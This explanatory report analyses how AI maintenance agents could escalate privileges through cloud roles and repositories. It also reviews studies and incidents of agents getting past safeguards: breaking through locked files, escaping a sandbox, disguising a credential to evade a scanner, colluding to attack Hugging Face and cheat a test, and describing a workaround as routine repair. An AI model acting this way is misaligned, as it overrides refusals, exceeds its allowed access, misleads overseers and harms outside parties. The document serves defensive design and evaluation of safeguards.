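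They represented a system as an access matrix, a grid with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (anything a subject can act on). Each cell lists the rights that its subject has over its object. Subjects are also objects, since one program may have rights over another.

The matrix changes through commands. For example, a command that lets a file's owner share it could be:

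if *own* is in (u, f), then enter *read* into (v, f).

Here u is the owner, v is another user and f is the file. In general, a command checks that certain rights are present and then makes a fixed list of changes. It can enter or delete rights, and create or destroy subjects and objects. It can't check that a right is absent, and it can't loop.

A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't contain it. The starting matrix is unsafe for that right if any sequence of commands leads to a leak. Leaks are often harmless. For example, an owner causes one by sharing a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. The booking company would leave out its administrators, who can grant any right, and check which rights the agent and the pipeline could leak by acting together.

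Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every matrix and every set of commands. Their proof uses the Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along an unlimited tape and replaces one symbol at a time according to a fixed table. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will ever reach a chosen final state.

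An access matrix can simulate any Turing machine. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. If the machine is at that cell, another right records the machine's state. Each command performs one move by replacing these rights, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine enters that state. An algorithm that always detected leaks could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine enters its final state, which no algorithm can do.

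The answer changes if the commands are more restricted:

| Commands allowed | Can an algorithm always decide whether a right leaks? |
|---|---|
| Any | No |
| Any that create nothing | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
| Only those that make a single change | Yes |
| No deletions, and each command tests at most two rights | No |
| No deletions, and each command tests only one right | Yes |

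The results about systems without deletions come from later work by Harrison and Ruzzo, which Bishop summarises in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. Allowing only single changes is too restrictive for most real systems, because creating a file and assigning it an owner takes two changes.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) identifies an error in the original paper's proof about single-change commands and another in its argument about leaks to a particular object. It repairs the proof, and the main results stand.

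Tripunitara and Li also found that people had been using "safe" for several different properties. Suppose an administrator removes the agent's right to delete old backups and later restores it. The 1976 definition counts this as a leak because the cell lacked the right just before the change, but a definition that compares the cell with the starting matrix does not. A defender usually wants to know only whether a particular agent can gain a particular right over a particular resource. They proved that no algorithm can always answer this narrower question either.

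### A model with a quick answer

The take-grant model avoids the problem by fixing the commands in advance. Jones, Lipton and Snyder published its fast test in 1976, the same year as the impossibility result, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*. The model represents a system as a graph in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Two of these rights are special, and subjects can change the graph in only four ways:

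- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- Create: x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights that it has.

The main question is whether x can ever obtain a particular right over z. If the graph contains only subjects, some subject must already have the right, and a path of take or grant arrows must connect that subject to x. The arrows' directions don't matter if the subjects cooperate, because one of them can create an intermediary through which rights pass either way. Bishop calls a group of subjects connected like this an island. Every member of an island can obtain any right that another member has. Passive objects such as files can also connect islands, but only through certain sequences of arrows.

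A program can test these requirements in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects may create any number of new objects, because the requirements refer only to the original graph.

*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) also shows when a subject can obtain a right that no owner has granted, and how many subjects must take part. If a chain of steps that gives the agent such a right needs only the agent and a pipeline that runs whatever it receives, the company should fix it sooner than one that needs an administrator's help. The basic test assumes that every subject cooperates perfectly, which is too pessimistic about most administrators but quite accurate for an unsupervised pipeline.

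### What the theory implies for one cloud account

The impossibility result rules out a checker that works for every possible system, but it doesn't prevent a company from proving that one account is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages: no algorithm can detect every ambiguous grammar, but people can still prove that a particular grammar is unambiguous.

Suppose an account has ten identities, twenty resources and five kinds of right, and nobody can create more. The matrix has 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 possible entries, each present or absent, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible matrices. That number is finite, so the question is decidable in principle, but no computer could check them all.

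A useful shortcut is to let rights accumulate and ignore every removal. The analysis can then add at most 1,000 entries, so it must stop within 1,000 rounds. As long as it also counts the lifting of a refusal as a gain, it can only overstate what the agent might obtain. It may report chains that do not exist, but if it finds none, there are none among the links it includes.

In a real account, somebody can usually create new roles, which would add rows to the matrix. The company can still check the separation condition using only the roles that exist now, because the maintenance agent would have to reach the control plane before it could create a role, and the condition would already have failed by then.

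Even a complete proof would cover only the model. Bishop calls a model safe if it never permits an unwanted transfer, and a system secure only if it correctly implements a safe model. Analysing the company's roles won't reveal a bug in the cloud provider's own access check.

### The chain through the repository

Suppose the booking company's pipeline installs permission files as well as software, so its role may change policies. The agent can merge changes into the repository, and the pipeline runs what the repository contains:

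```
agent --merges into--> repository --feeds--> pipeline --acts as--> pipeline role
  ^                                                                      |
  |                                                                 may change
  |                                                                      v
  +----------------------- set the rights of ----------------------- policies
```

The agent has no listed right to change policies, but following the arrows leads back to the policies that limit it. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, an analyser for AWS, calculate effective rights by repeating a simple step. If A(y) is the set of rights that identity y has so far, its new set is

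A′(y) = A(y) ∪ A(x₁) ∪ A(x₂) ∪ …,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the identities whose rights currently flow to y. The calculation stops when a round changes nothing. Treating the agent's influence over the pipeline as such a flow gives these results:

| Round | Rights the agent gains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None beyond its listed rights | These come from its own role |
| 1 | Install software on the live servers; change policies | Code it has merged runs with the pipeline's role |
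| 2 | Any right that the account's policies can grant | Whoever can change policies can grant the right |
| 3 | None | The agent already has everything within reach |

The permissions boundary that protected the company from a careless administrator is one of these policies, so it no longer offers protection. The organisation's ban on deleting backups labelled "keep" may still apply if the pipeline's role has no rights outside this account. But the agent could gain the right to remove the labels unless the organisation's policy protects them too. If it does, the nightly job that legitimately removes old labels would also need protection.

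Several changes look as if they would break the chain:

| Change | Does it break the chain? |
|---|---|
| Move the permission files to a repository the agent can't edit | No, because the agent's code still runs with a role that may change policies |
| Take away the agent's right to start deployments | No, because the next deployment someone else starts will run the same code |
| Take away the agent's right to merge | Yes, if a person reads each change and the pipeline never runs unmerged code with this role |
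| Take away the pipeline role's right to change policies | Yes, whatever the agent merges |

Moving the permission files isn't enough by itself. The best single change is to stop the pipeline's role from changing policies, because this doesn't depend on a reviewer. The company must also check that the role can't act as another identity that can still change them. A second pipeline, with its own repository and role, could install the permission files after a person approves them. Permissions rarely change, so this would add little work.

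After this change, the agent could still do more than its listed rights allow, because code it has merged would keep running on the live servers. That code could damage bookings but could no longer rewrite the policies that limit the agent.

### How analysers look for chains

A company with hundreds of roles needs software to do this search. Cloud providers call their permission systems identity and access management, or IAM. Hu and Khurshid reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and identified five ways for rights to spread between identities. Each has a counterpart at the booking company:

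| How rights spread | Example to look for |
|---|---|
| An identity asks the control plane to give it more rights | An agent whose role includes permission management |
| An identity has a service grant the rights for it | A pipeline that applies whatever settings it receives |
| An identity joins another that already has the rights | A support account that can add itself to the administrators' group |
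| An identity changes code that runs with someone else's rights | An agent that merges into the repository |
| An identity creates or resets another's credentials | A helpdesk tool that can reset an administrator's password |

Rights spread in this way in the 2019 breach at the US bank Capital One, which exposed the records of more than 100 million customers. According to Hu and Khurshid, the attacker used an overly broad role on one server to take on a second role that could read the stored data. A review of the server's role alone would not have shown direct access to that data.

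TAC found every chain in three sets of tests. Three existing analysers missed between 12 and 26 per cent of 500 artificial cases and between 29 and 39 per cent of 31 public ones. All three missed both real company configurations, whose chains had at least five steps. One of the analysers tracks only how users and roles sign in as one another, so it can't detect a chain that passes through code, such as the booking company's.

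Hu and Khurshid wrote both the analyser and the artificial cases, which favours their own tool, and two real configurations are a very small sample. But the other tools' failures are still worrying, because a company might reasonably take a clean report from one of them as evidence that its roles are safe.

Other analysers use model checking, which explores the states that a system can reach. In *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, Shevrin and Margalit (2023) translate an organisation's identities and policies into a logical formula. A solver looks for a way to reach a chosen target in one step, then in two, and so on, and returns the first chain it finds. If an attacker could edit a policy, the model uses the worst possible edit. It also allows for only a fixed number of new roles, which keeps the search finite.

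The same paper explains why an administrator must do more than prevent an identity from changing its own rights. In one example, a role that can manage other roles is explicitly banned from changing itself, but it can still get around a restriction on confidential files. The six cyber agencies' advice to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges therefore needs to cover other identities' privileges too.

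A security team at a large financial institution tried the model checker on its pre-production setup of about 100 accounts. Of the team's 141 requests, 99 returned at least one chain. Shevrin and Margalit estimated that about half of the findings needed fixing, since some of the shortest chains were intended access. In one case, somebody had apparently copied a policy from another account without updating the account numbers, so a deny rule in it had no effect. Changing one policy usually broke most of the chains to a target.

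This is better evidence about real companies than the artificial tests, though it comes from one institution before its policies went live. It suggests that experienced teams do leave chains in place and can usually fix them with little effort once they know about them.

### What analysers miss

The other 42 requests returned nothing within ten steps, but that doesn't prove that no chain exists. Shevrin and Margalit left out the part of the algorithm that could have proved this. They describe their model as neither complete nor sound, meaning it can miss real chains and report impossible ones. For instance, it ignores network rules and assumes that an attacker can meet any condition about internet addresses.

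A more serious omission for agents is that an analyser that reads only permission settings misses credentials left in files. If the agent can open a configuration file that contains an administrator's key, it effectively has the administrator's rights, but nothing in the settings links the two. Such an analysis would miss a credential like the token used at PocketOS. A company can partly fix this by scanning for credentials first. Shevrin and Margalit's tool lets the user choose which identities an attacker already controls, so the company could start the analysis with both the agent and the owner of each key it finds.

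Both analysers may also miss the repository, because they model AWS and don't cover who can merge code in a repository hosted elsewhere. An analysis starting from the agent's cloud role would then miss the chain at the booking company, even if it modelled the pipeline's role fully. The company would have to add the first arrow itself, or start a second search from the pipeline's role.

The models also go out of date. Hu and Khurshid manually extracted their 219 templates for spreading rights, and somebody has to add new ones when AWS adds services. Incomplete information causes further misses. When a customer won't disclose the full configuration, one version of TAC asks the customer questions. It missed 57 per cent of the artificial cases after ten questions and 27 per cent after a hundred.

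Hu and Khurshid suggest running the analyser on every change to the permissions before anyone installs it. This would catch many chains early. But if the check runs in the agent's own pipeline, the agent may be able to switch it off. The analyser and its settings therefore belong in E, with everything else that enforcement relies on.

### Assistants that could change settings

Short attack chains can be just as serious. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed that planted instructions could make GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, change its own settings so that it no longer asked the user for approval. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) describes both this finding and his later one, that coding assistants on the same computer could be led to change one another's settings.

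Willison wrote in September 2025 that "sensible agents" had locked down their ability to change their own settings. He didn't say which vendors had done this or how. The lock didn't cover the newer problem, which Rehberger thought the industry had mitigated poorly.

The separation condition explains why. Even if assistant A can't edit its own settings, they are still in R if A can edit B's settings and B can edit A's. In the take-grant model, the two assistants would form an island, where each can obtain any right the other has. The user could create this problem by installing both assistants, even if each vendor had protected its own product correctly.

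Claude Code's auto mode blocks such changes by default, but its classifier can miss some. A firmer protection is to run each assistant under its own operating-system account or in its own container, and to keep every settings file where no assistant can write. A container that includes a shared settings folder would not help. Willison concluded that he should start routinely running such tools in a locked-down container.

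Rehberger demonstrated these problems on developers' computers, and Willison's note gives no figures on how often attackers have exploited them. The products have also changed a good deal since then. The disclosures are still useful evidence of a design error that a company could easily repeat, for example by letting two maintenance agents deploy fixes to each other.

### Which view the evidence supports

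All four views depend on the separation condition, which is that the agent cannot change the controls that limit it. An agent that can change them might turn off approval prompts, regain a production role or disable a backup layer.

The evidence supports part of the view that correct permissions are enough. The booking company's chain was a configuration error. An ordinary program could have found it, and one change to a role would break it, without a better model or a more attentive reviewer.

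But the cross-agent disclosures are evidence against that view's other assumption, that an engineer will fix such errors permanently. Locking each assistant's settings worked only until a second assistant was added. A new role or service could reopen a chain in a cloud account in the same way. The companies most likely to rely on a clean report would also be depending on analysers that can miss credentials, repositories and long chains.

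On balance, this favours putting independent layers behind the permissions, at least for the few actions that a company must get right. The company can check that those layers have their own administrator and credentials without tracing every role in the account. The evidence also supports part of the case against standing write access, namely that no agent should be able to merge unreviewed changes into anything that runs with permission to change policies.

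## Whether agents stop when permission is refused

Controls can have gaps even when the agent can't change them. Somebody may have left a credential in a file or forgotten to label a backup. How much such a gap matters depends on what the agent does after a refusal.

Suppose the booking company's backup storage is full and AWS refuses to let the maintenance agent delete last night's copy. If the agent stops and reports this, an employee can buy more storage. But the agent might instead treat the refusal as a fault to repair and look for another way to free the space. If each further route has a 2 per cent chance of being open, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 routes works is

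1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

These invented numbers show why a permission limit with small gaps may be enough for an agent that stops when refused, but not for one that looks for a way around the limit.

An agent that keeps trying after a refusal is a problem for the view that correct permissions are enough, because it may find a configuration error before an engineer does. Anyone who relies on the model's judgement needs the agent to accept a refusal and ask a person. Those who favour independent layers of control do so largely because they expect the agent to keep trying. Withholding write access leaves the agent fewer ways around a refusal, but an agent that looks for other credentials may still gain it.

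### Locked files

*Door's Locked, Try the Window* (Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer, 2026) reports CircumEval tests of three agents on coding tasks that could not be completed without changing a locked file. The agents got round the lock in 40 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. Only an instruction to stop and report the problem reliably prevented this.

Newer models behaved similarly when nobody had told them what the lock meant. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had another model simulate the user and the computer from there. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file but got an error because the file was read-only. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each took some action to get past the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs.

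That error is ambiguous because file permissions on a developer's computer are often wrong, and fixing them is part of the job. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then did not bypass the read-only protection in any run. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and concluded that it had to work around it.

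So a clear rule helps a great deal with some models. But a model with no failures in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3 per cent, and the agents were working on a simulated computer through a mock harness. They don't seem to have been playing along with a test, since none of them said outright that it was in one.

In another scenario, a service rejected the agent's credential, but a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's credential in only 1 to 6 of 100 runs. However, Lim and Neo found that in some runs the agent never came across that credential, so the figure understates how often agents use one when they find it.

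An agent may also fail to tell the company about a workaround. In one run without the written rule, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that a file's protection was deliberate, removed the protection, and described each step as a routine repair. The booking company should therefore record refusals at the database or the control plane and not rely on the agent's summary of its work.

### Persistence within the rules

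Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran twelve agents on 89 command-line tasks with and without limits enforced by the operating system. The strictest setting restricted network connections, writable folders and administrator rights, and nobody told the agents about it. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under these limits, the share of runs that succeeded fell from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent. Early stops barely rose, from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution.

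Under the strictest limits, about a third of the runs with complete records included at least one refusal. Runs with at least one refused network connection averaged more than ten of them.

Much of this persistence was what an employer would want. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs by one agent and found that nearly all the extra cost came from building a permitted substitute for something the limits had blocked, such as compiling a tool the agent couldn't download. But an agent looking for a permitted route may behave just like one that is about to find a forbidden route.

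The early-stop figure is based on how long failed runs lasted, so an agent that worked for an hour and then honestly reported the limit would count as having produced a wrong solution. The experiment also measured the downsides of the limits, not how well they restrained agents.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a new internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying when it met a limit in its environment, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

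In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step, so the same sandbox would have looked adequate in tests with them.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model because the scanner had detected a credential. The model disguised the credential and said openly that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

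OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from these incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the agent was allowed to kill if it hadn't timed out. On a live server, that could cause an outage, so the booking company might consider it more severe. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

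### The Hugging Face incident

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI also linked its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit software flaws, in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
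| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over an internal service that supplies software packages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and blocks the flaw they used |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw |
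| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production system |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, links it to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

The agents gained administrator-level access to one group of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

In early July, agents found a new gap almost as soon as the tests resumed, although OpenAI had closed the one it knew about. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then bypassed them.

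METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unintended channel, and that about 700 of them joined an attack. They mostly recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test. Knowingly exceeding their task is a more serious failure than misreading an error message about a locked file.

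The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were trying to find the answers to the test, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

It is also debatable how avoidable the attack was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR's three investigators couldn't settle this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation. They spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read the agents' records, though they said these tools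 were often unreliable.

### How far this applies to ordinary work

These results may not apply to maintenance agents, which can usually finish their work by permitted means. Many of the agents studied had tasks they couldn't complete. CircumEval set such tasks deliberately. In ExploitGym they were accidental but had a large effect. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that found the channel were a small minority.

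An agent may be given a task it can't complete because somebody has deleted a file it needs or an administrator has forgotten to grant a necessary right. OpenAI's report describes a case from May in which an agent was given an ordinary office task in training, completing a spreadsheet, but couldn't open the linked documents. It tried to attack an internal service to get internet access, but the attempt failed.

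Another objection is that OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the product version of the harness and its instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. This is the best evidence that a commercial agent would behave better, but it comes from OpenAI, and METR didn't check it.

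Some widely reported incidents involved no refusal. The UK AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, and some agents attacked real systems outside them. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests. Nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which the institute considers a possible cause, according to OpenAI. Cases like this and the Replit deletion, where only an instruction restricted the agent, show agents leaving their assigned task but not what they do when a control refuses them.

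There is also no reliable rate for ordinary deployments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. The total number of tasks is unknown, so these incidents can't be converted into a rate. The closest available figure comes from OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, about one per 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, about one per 740.

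A low rate per task can hide a high rate per refusal. Let r be the share of tasks in which the agent meets a refusal and has no permitted way to finish, w the chance that it then tries a forbidden way, and g the chance that it finds one open. In N tasks, the expected number of successful workarounds is

N × r × w × g.

If r were one in 1,000 and all of Astra's flags came from such refusals, Astra would have misbehaved after about 63 per cent of those refusals. This is only an illustration, because the flags covered other misbehaviour too. At one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, an agent that handled 100 tasks a day would be flagged, on average, once every two weeks or so.

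### Newer models and better training

OpenAI presents Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and the flags support this overall. However, Socket notes that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which should worry a company with a stray credential. In simulations that UK AISI reported in September 2026, Astra also carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A model can evidently get better at staying within scope in everyday coding while getting worse at it in a more dangerous setting.

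Training can make persistence worse. When the intended tools failed during training, some of OpenAI's models probed the surrounding systems for another way to finish, and the scoring rewarded them if they succeeded. OpenAI found that this probing increased over one of the training runs that produced the model that led the Hugging Face attack.

The natural remedy is to reward an agent for reporting that it can't finish a task within its limits. OpenAI has trained for better memory of instructions, and it credits Astra's improvement to changes in the training data and in how it grades the model's behaviour. Those are steps in the right direction, but OpenAI's count of flags doesn't show how often an agent stops and reports when it is refused permission. Training an agent to give up at every refusal would go too far, because it would no longer use permitted substitutes like those Davidovich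 and colleagues observed.

### What a designer should assume

The booking company should assume that its agent will sometimes keep trying after a refusal and may find a gap that staff have missed. US agencies advise designing for agents that find misconfigurations for the same reason. This assumption is cautious and will be wrong for most tasks. But for an action that must never happen, such as deleting recent backups, the company should set w to 1 and focus on reducing g.

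There are still easy ways to reduce r and w. Giving the agent the rights it regularly needs means fewer refusals. Adding a written instruction to stop and report takes almost no effort, and the error message can say that the limit is deliberate and name the person to ask. Kimi K3's 13 runs are a good reason to keep the limit even when the agent has that instruction.

Refusals are also a useful warning. The company could have a program outside the agent count them, alert an employee, and suspend the agent's credential after several in a row. Somebody has to decide beforehand that an alert like the one on 27 June is enough to stop the work. The employee who receives the alert should either grant the missing permission or cancel the task, because otherwise the next run will be refused too.

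## Whether separate safeguards fail together

If an agent keeps trying to get past a safeguard that has blocked it, a company will want a second safeguard behind the first. The second adds less protection the more often both fail on the same action.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose two safeguards each miss 5 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 0.25 per cent of harmful actions get past both (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025).

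Some failures have a common cause, meaning that one fault or action defeats both safeguards at once. A stolen administrator login is an example. Let p be the failure rate of each safeguard and b the share of those failures that they have in common. Each safeguard fails for reasons of its own at the rate (1 − b)p, and the common cause defeats both at the rate bp. The joint failure rate is then about

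(1 − b)²p² + bp.

With p at 5 per cent and b at 0.2, this gives 1.16 per cent, more than four times the 0.25 per cent expected if the safeguards failed independently. Reliability engineers call b the beta factor. The table assumes that the common cause also defeats any third safeguard.

| Share of failures in common | Both of two safeguards fail | All three safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
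| 0.05 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| 0.2 | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.56% | 2.50% |

At b = 0.2, adding a third safeguard barely lowers the joint failure rate, while reducing b to 0.05 more than halves it. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered controls on generative AI, states that in general, extra layers can't guarantee a joint failure rate below the probability of the common cause.

Two safeguards can also fail together without sharing any component, because some harmful actions are hard for anyone to recognise. Suppose one action in ten is hard, and each safeguard misses 41 per cent of hard actions and 1 per cent of easy ones. Each still misses 5 per cent overall. But both miss 1.69 per cent, even if their misses on any particular action are independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the difference as a covariance. If f(x) and g(x) are the chances that the two safeguards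 miss action x, the joint rate is

E[f]E[g] + Cov(f, g),

where E is the average over all actions. The covariance is positive whenever the same actions tend to be hard for both.

### Many attempts

An agent may try more than once, and the risk then grows as it did with a single reviewer's misses. At 0.25 per cent per attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts gets past both safeguards is

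1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

At 1.16 per cent per attempt, success is practically certain, and even 100 attempts give a 69 per cent chance.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. Applying a fixed rule to the same command has the same result every time, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a refused command. If the 5 per cent is the chance that an administrator left a gap, a thousand identical attempts don't make it more likely that the gap exists. But an agent that uses each refusal to change its approach may do better over time, and one that disables a safeguard changes the odds for every later attempt.

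Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this dependence for attacks on chat models in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They ran the same automated attack twice against an unprotected model and compared which harmful requests succeeded. The correlation between the two runs was 0.62, where independent runs would give about zero. The 92 per cent figure therefore illustrates the risk at scale, but it is too high for an agent that repeats itself and may be too low for one that learns.

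### Which safeguards miss the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a preprint, provides the best measurement for agent actions. It tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges on the same 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

The rules missed 13.4 per cent of those 560, and one of the models missed 10.5 per cent. Both missed the same case 1.3 per cent of the time, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent. For a pair of models that each missed 10.5 per cent, the expected overlap was 1.1 per cent, but the actual overlap was 5.2 per cent, so each model missed about half of what the other missed.

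Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the joint miss rate and g the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The pair of models is worth about 1.3 layers and the rules with one model about 2.1. The invented safeguards with b = 0.2 are worth about 1.5.

Using a second judge from a different vendor didn't help much. When Yang counted requests for human review as misses, an OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge together were equivalent to 1.26 layers. Pairs from a single vendor ranged from 1.22 to 1.32 by the same count.

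This is a problem for a company that plans to have one model check another, but it supports mixed arrangements like Claude Code's auto mode, which applies written rules before the classifier. Still, rules can fail independently of the models and be of little use. The rules missed 52.9 per cent of the test cases about cloud identity, secrets and deployment, which most resemble the maintenance agent's work. Adding a set of cloud rules reduced the rules' misses by a fifth but caught nothing that three models together had missed.

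Yang also does not claim that the rules and the models fail independently. The data show no correlation, but the intervals are wide, and the rules and models overlapped considerably on risky code collected by another team. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks, but an attacker who knew the rules would look for actions that both layers miss.

### An experiment with four roles

Jing, who tested instructions alone as a baseline, built a system that divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate with 17 rules allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log for anything unresolved.

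The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 that disguise the danger, 31 that tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 that break part of the system to see whether it still refuses. Jing ran eight variants, from no controls to the full system inside an operating-system sandbox. The main measure is the share of 117 disguised attacks that a variant would let through, counting a request for approval as permission. Five of the variants show the progression:

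| Variant | Attacks let through | Tampering with approvals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | No approvals to tamper with |
| Gate that reads the command's text | 43.6% | 2 of 27 cases |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 61.3% |
| All four roles, with a check of the file's contents | 30.8% | 90.3% |
| The same, inside the sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% |

The last two steps each add one mechanism. The file check helped greatly against tampering but not at all against disguised commands, while the sandbox helped greatly against disguised commands but not against tampering. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the four roles had let through. These layers cover different failures, but Jing has no benchmark variant with the sandbox alone, so the results can't show whether the gate and the sandbox fail independently.

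The safeguards refused 6 of the 54 normal operations, or 11.1 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 22 per cent. All six refusals happened because the gate allowed work in folders that the sandbox didn't.

The study is a preprint by one author, who tested a single Windows computer. The 7.7 per cent comes from a model of the sandbox, because running every attack for real would have been destructive. When Jing ran 94 of the commands against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and 5 of those took effect, or 7.6 per cent. The similar rates give only limited support to the model, because it had predicted none of those five. One was a deletion outside the permitted folders, which succeeded because the sandbox restricted deletions less widely than writes. Comparing results with the real sandbox on and off gives stronger evidence. Turning it off let through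 45 of 88 commands that it had stopped, and turning it on let through none that had failed without it.

Jing also assumes that the agent can't change the gate, the policy or the log. The booking company's agent can change policies through the repository and the pipeline, so the company couldn't expect similar results until it closed that route.

### Other experiments with layers added or removed

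Adding a sandbox helped little in the tests reported in *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026). A list of permitted tools failed to stop 66 of 74 attacks on a coding agent, and adding a command sandbox like those in commercial products reduced this only to 56. Many of the attacks exploited a weakness in both controls: they approve a name, such as a file path, but a later step acts on something else that the name leads to. Commey's own system, which bases its decisions on the actual file or program, failed to stop 2 attacks and held 14 more for review. It completed 43 of 46 legitimate operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. Commey chose the attacks to exploit this weakness, so the comparison probably overstates the new system's advantage.

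That system generates the rules for its main check and its sandbox from one policy file. This should prevent mismatches like the one that blocked six of Jing's normal operations. But an error in the file may weaken both checks, so the company would accept a common cause of failure in return for fewer wrongful refusals.

Adding a component can even undo an existing safeguard. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave a coding agent a sandbox with no network access. No attack caused observable harm, but the agent finished only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks involved uploading a report. They then added a program outside the sandbox that sent approved requests for the agent. The uploads worked again, but planted instructions could also get secrets sent out again, because the approval covered the destination but not the contents.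 The tests were small and used a single model, but a company could easily make the same change after staff complain that the sandbox is too strict.

Adding safeguards also increases wrongful refusals. Two layers that each refuse 5 per cent of legitimate work would together refuse 9.75 per cent if they did so independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that such estimates can be too low. Their set of seven chat safeguards refused 83 per cent of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60 per cent predicted from the individual results.

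### What an approval covers

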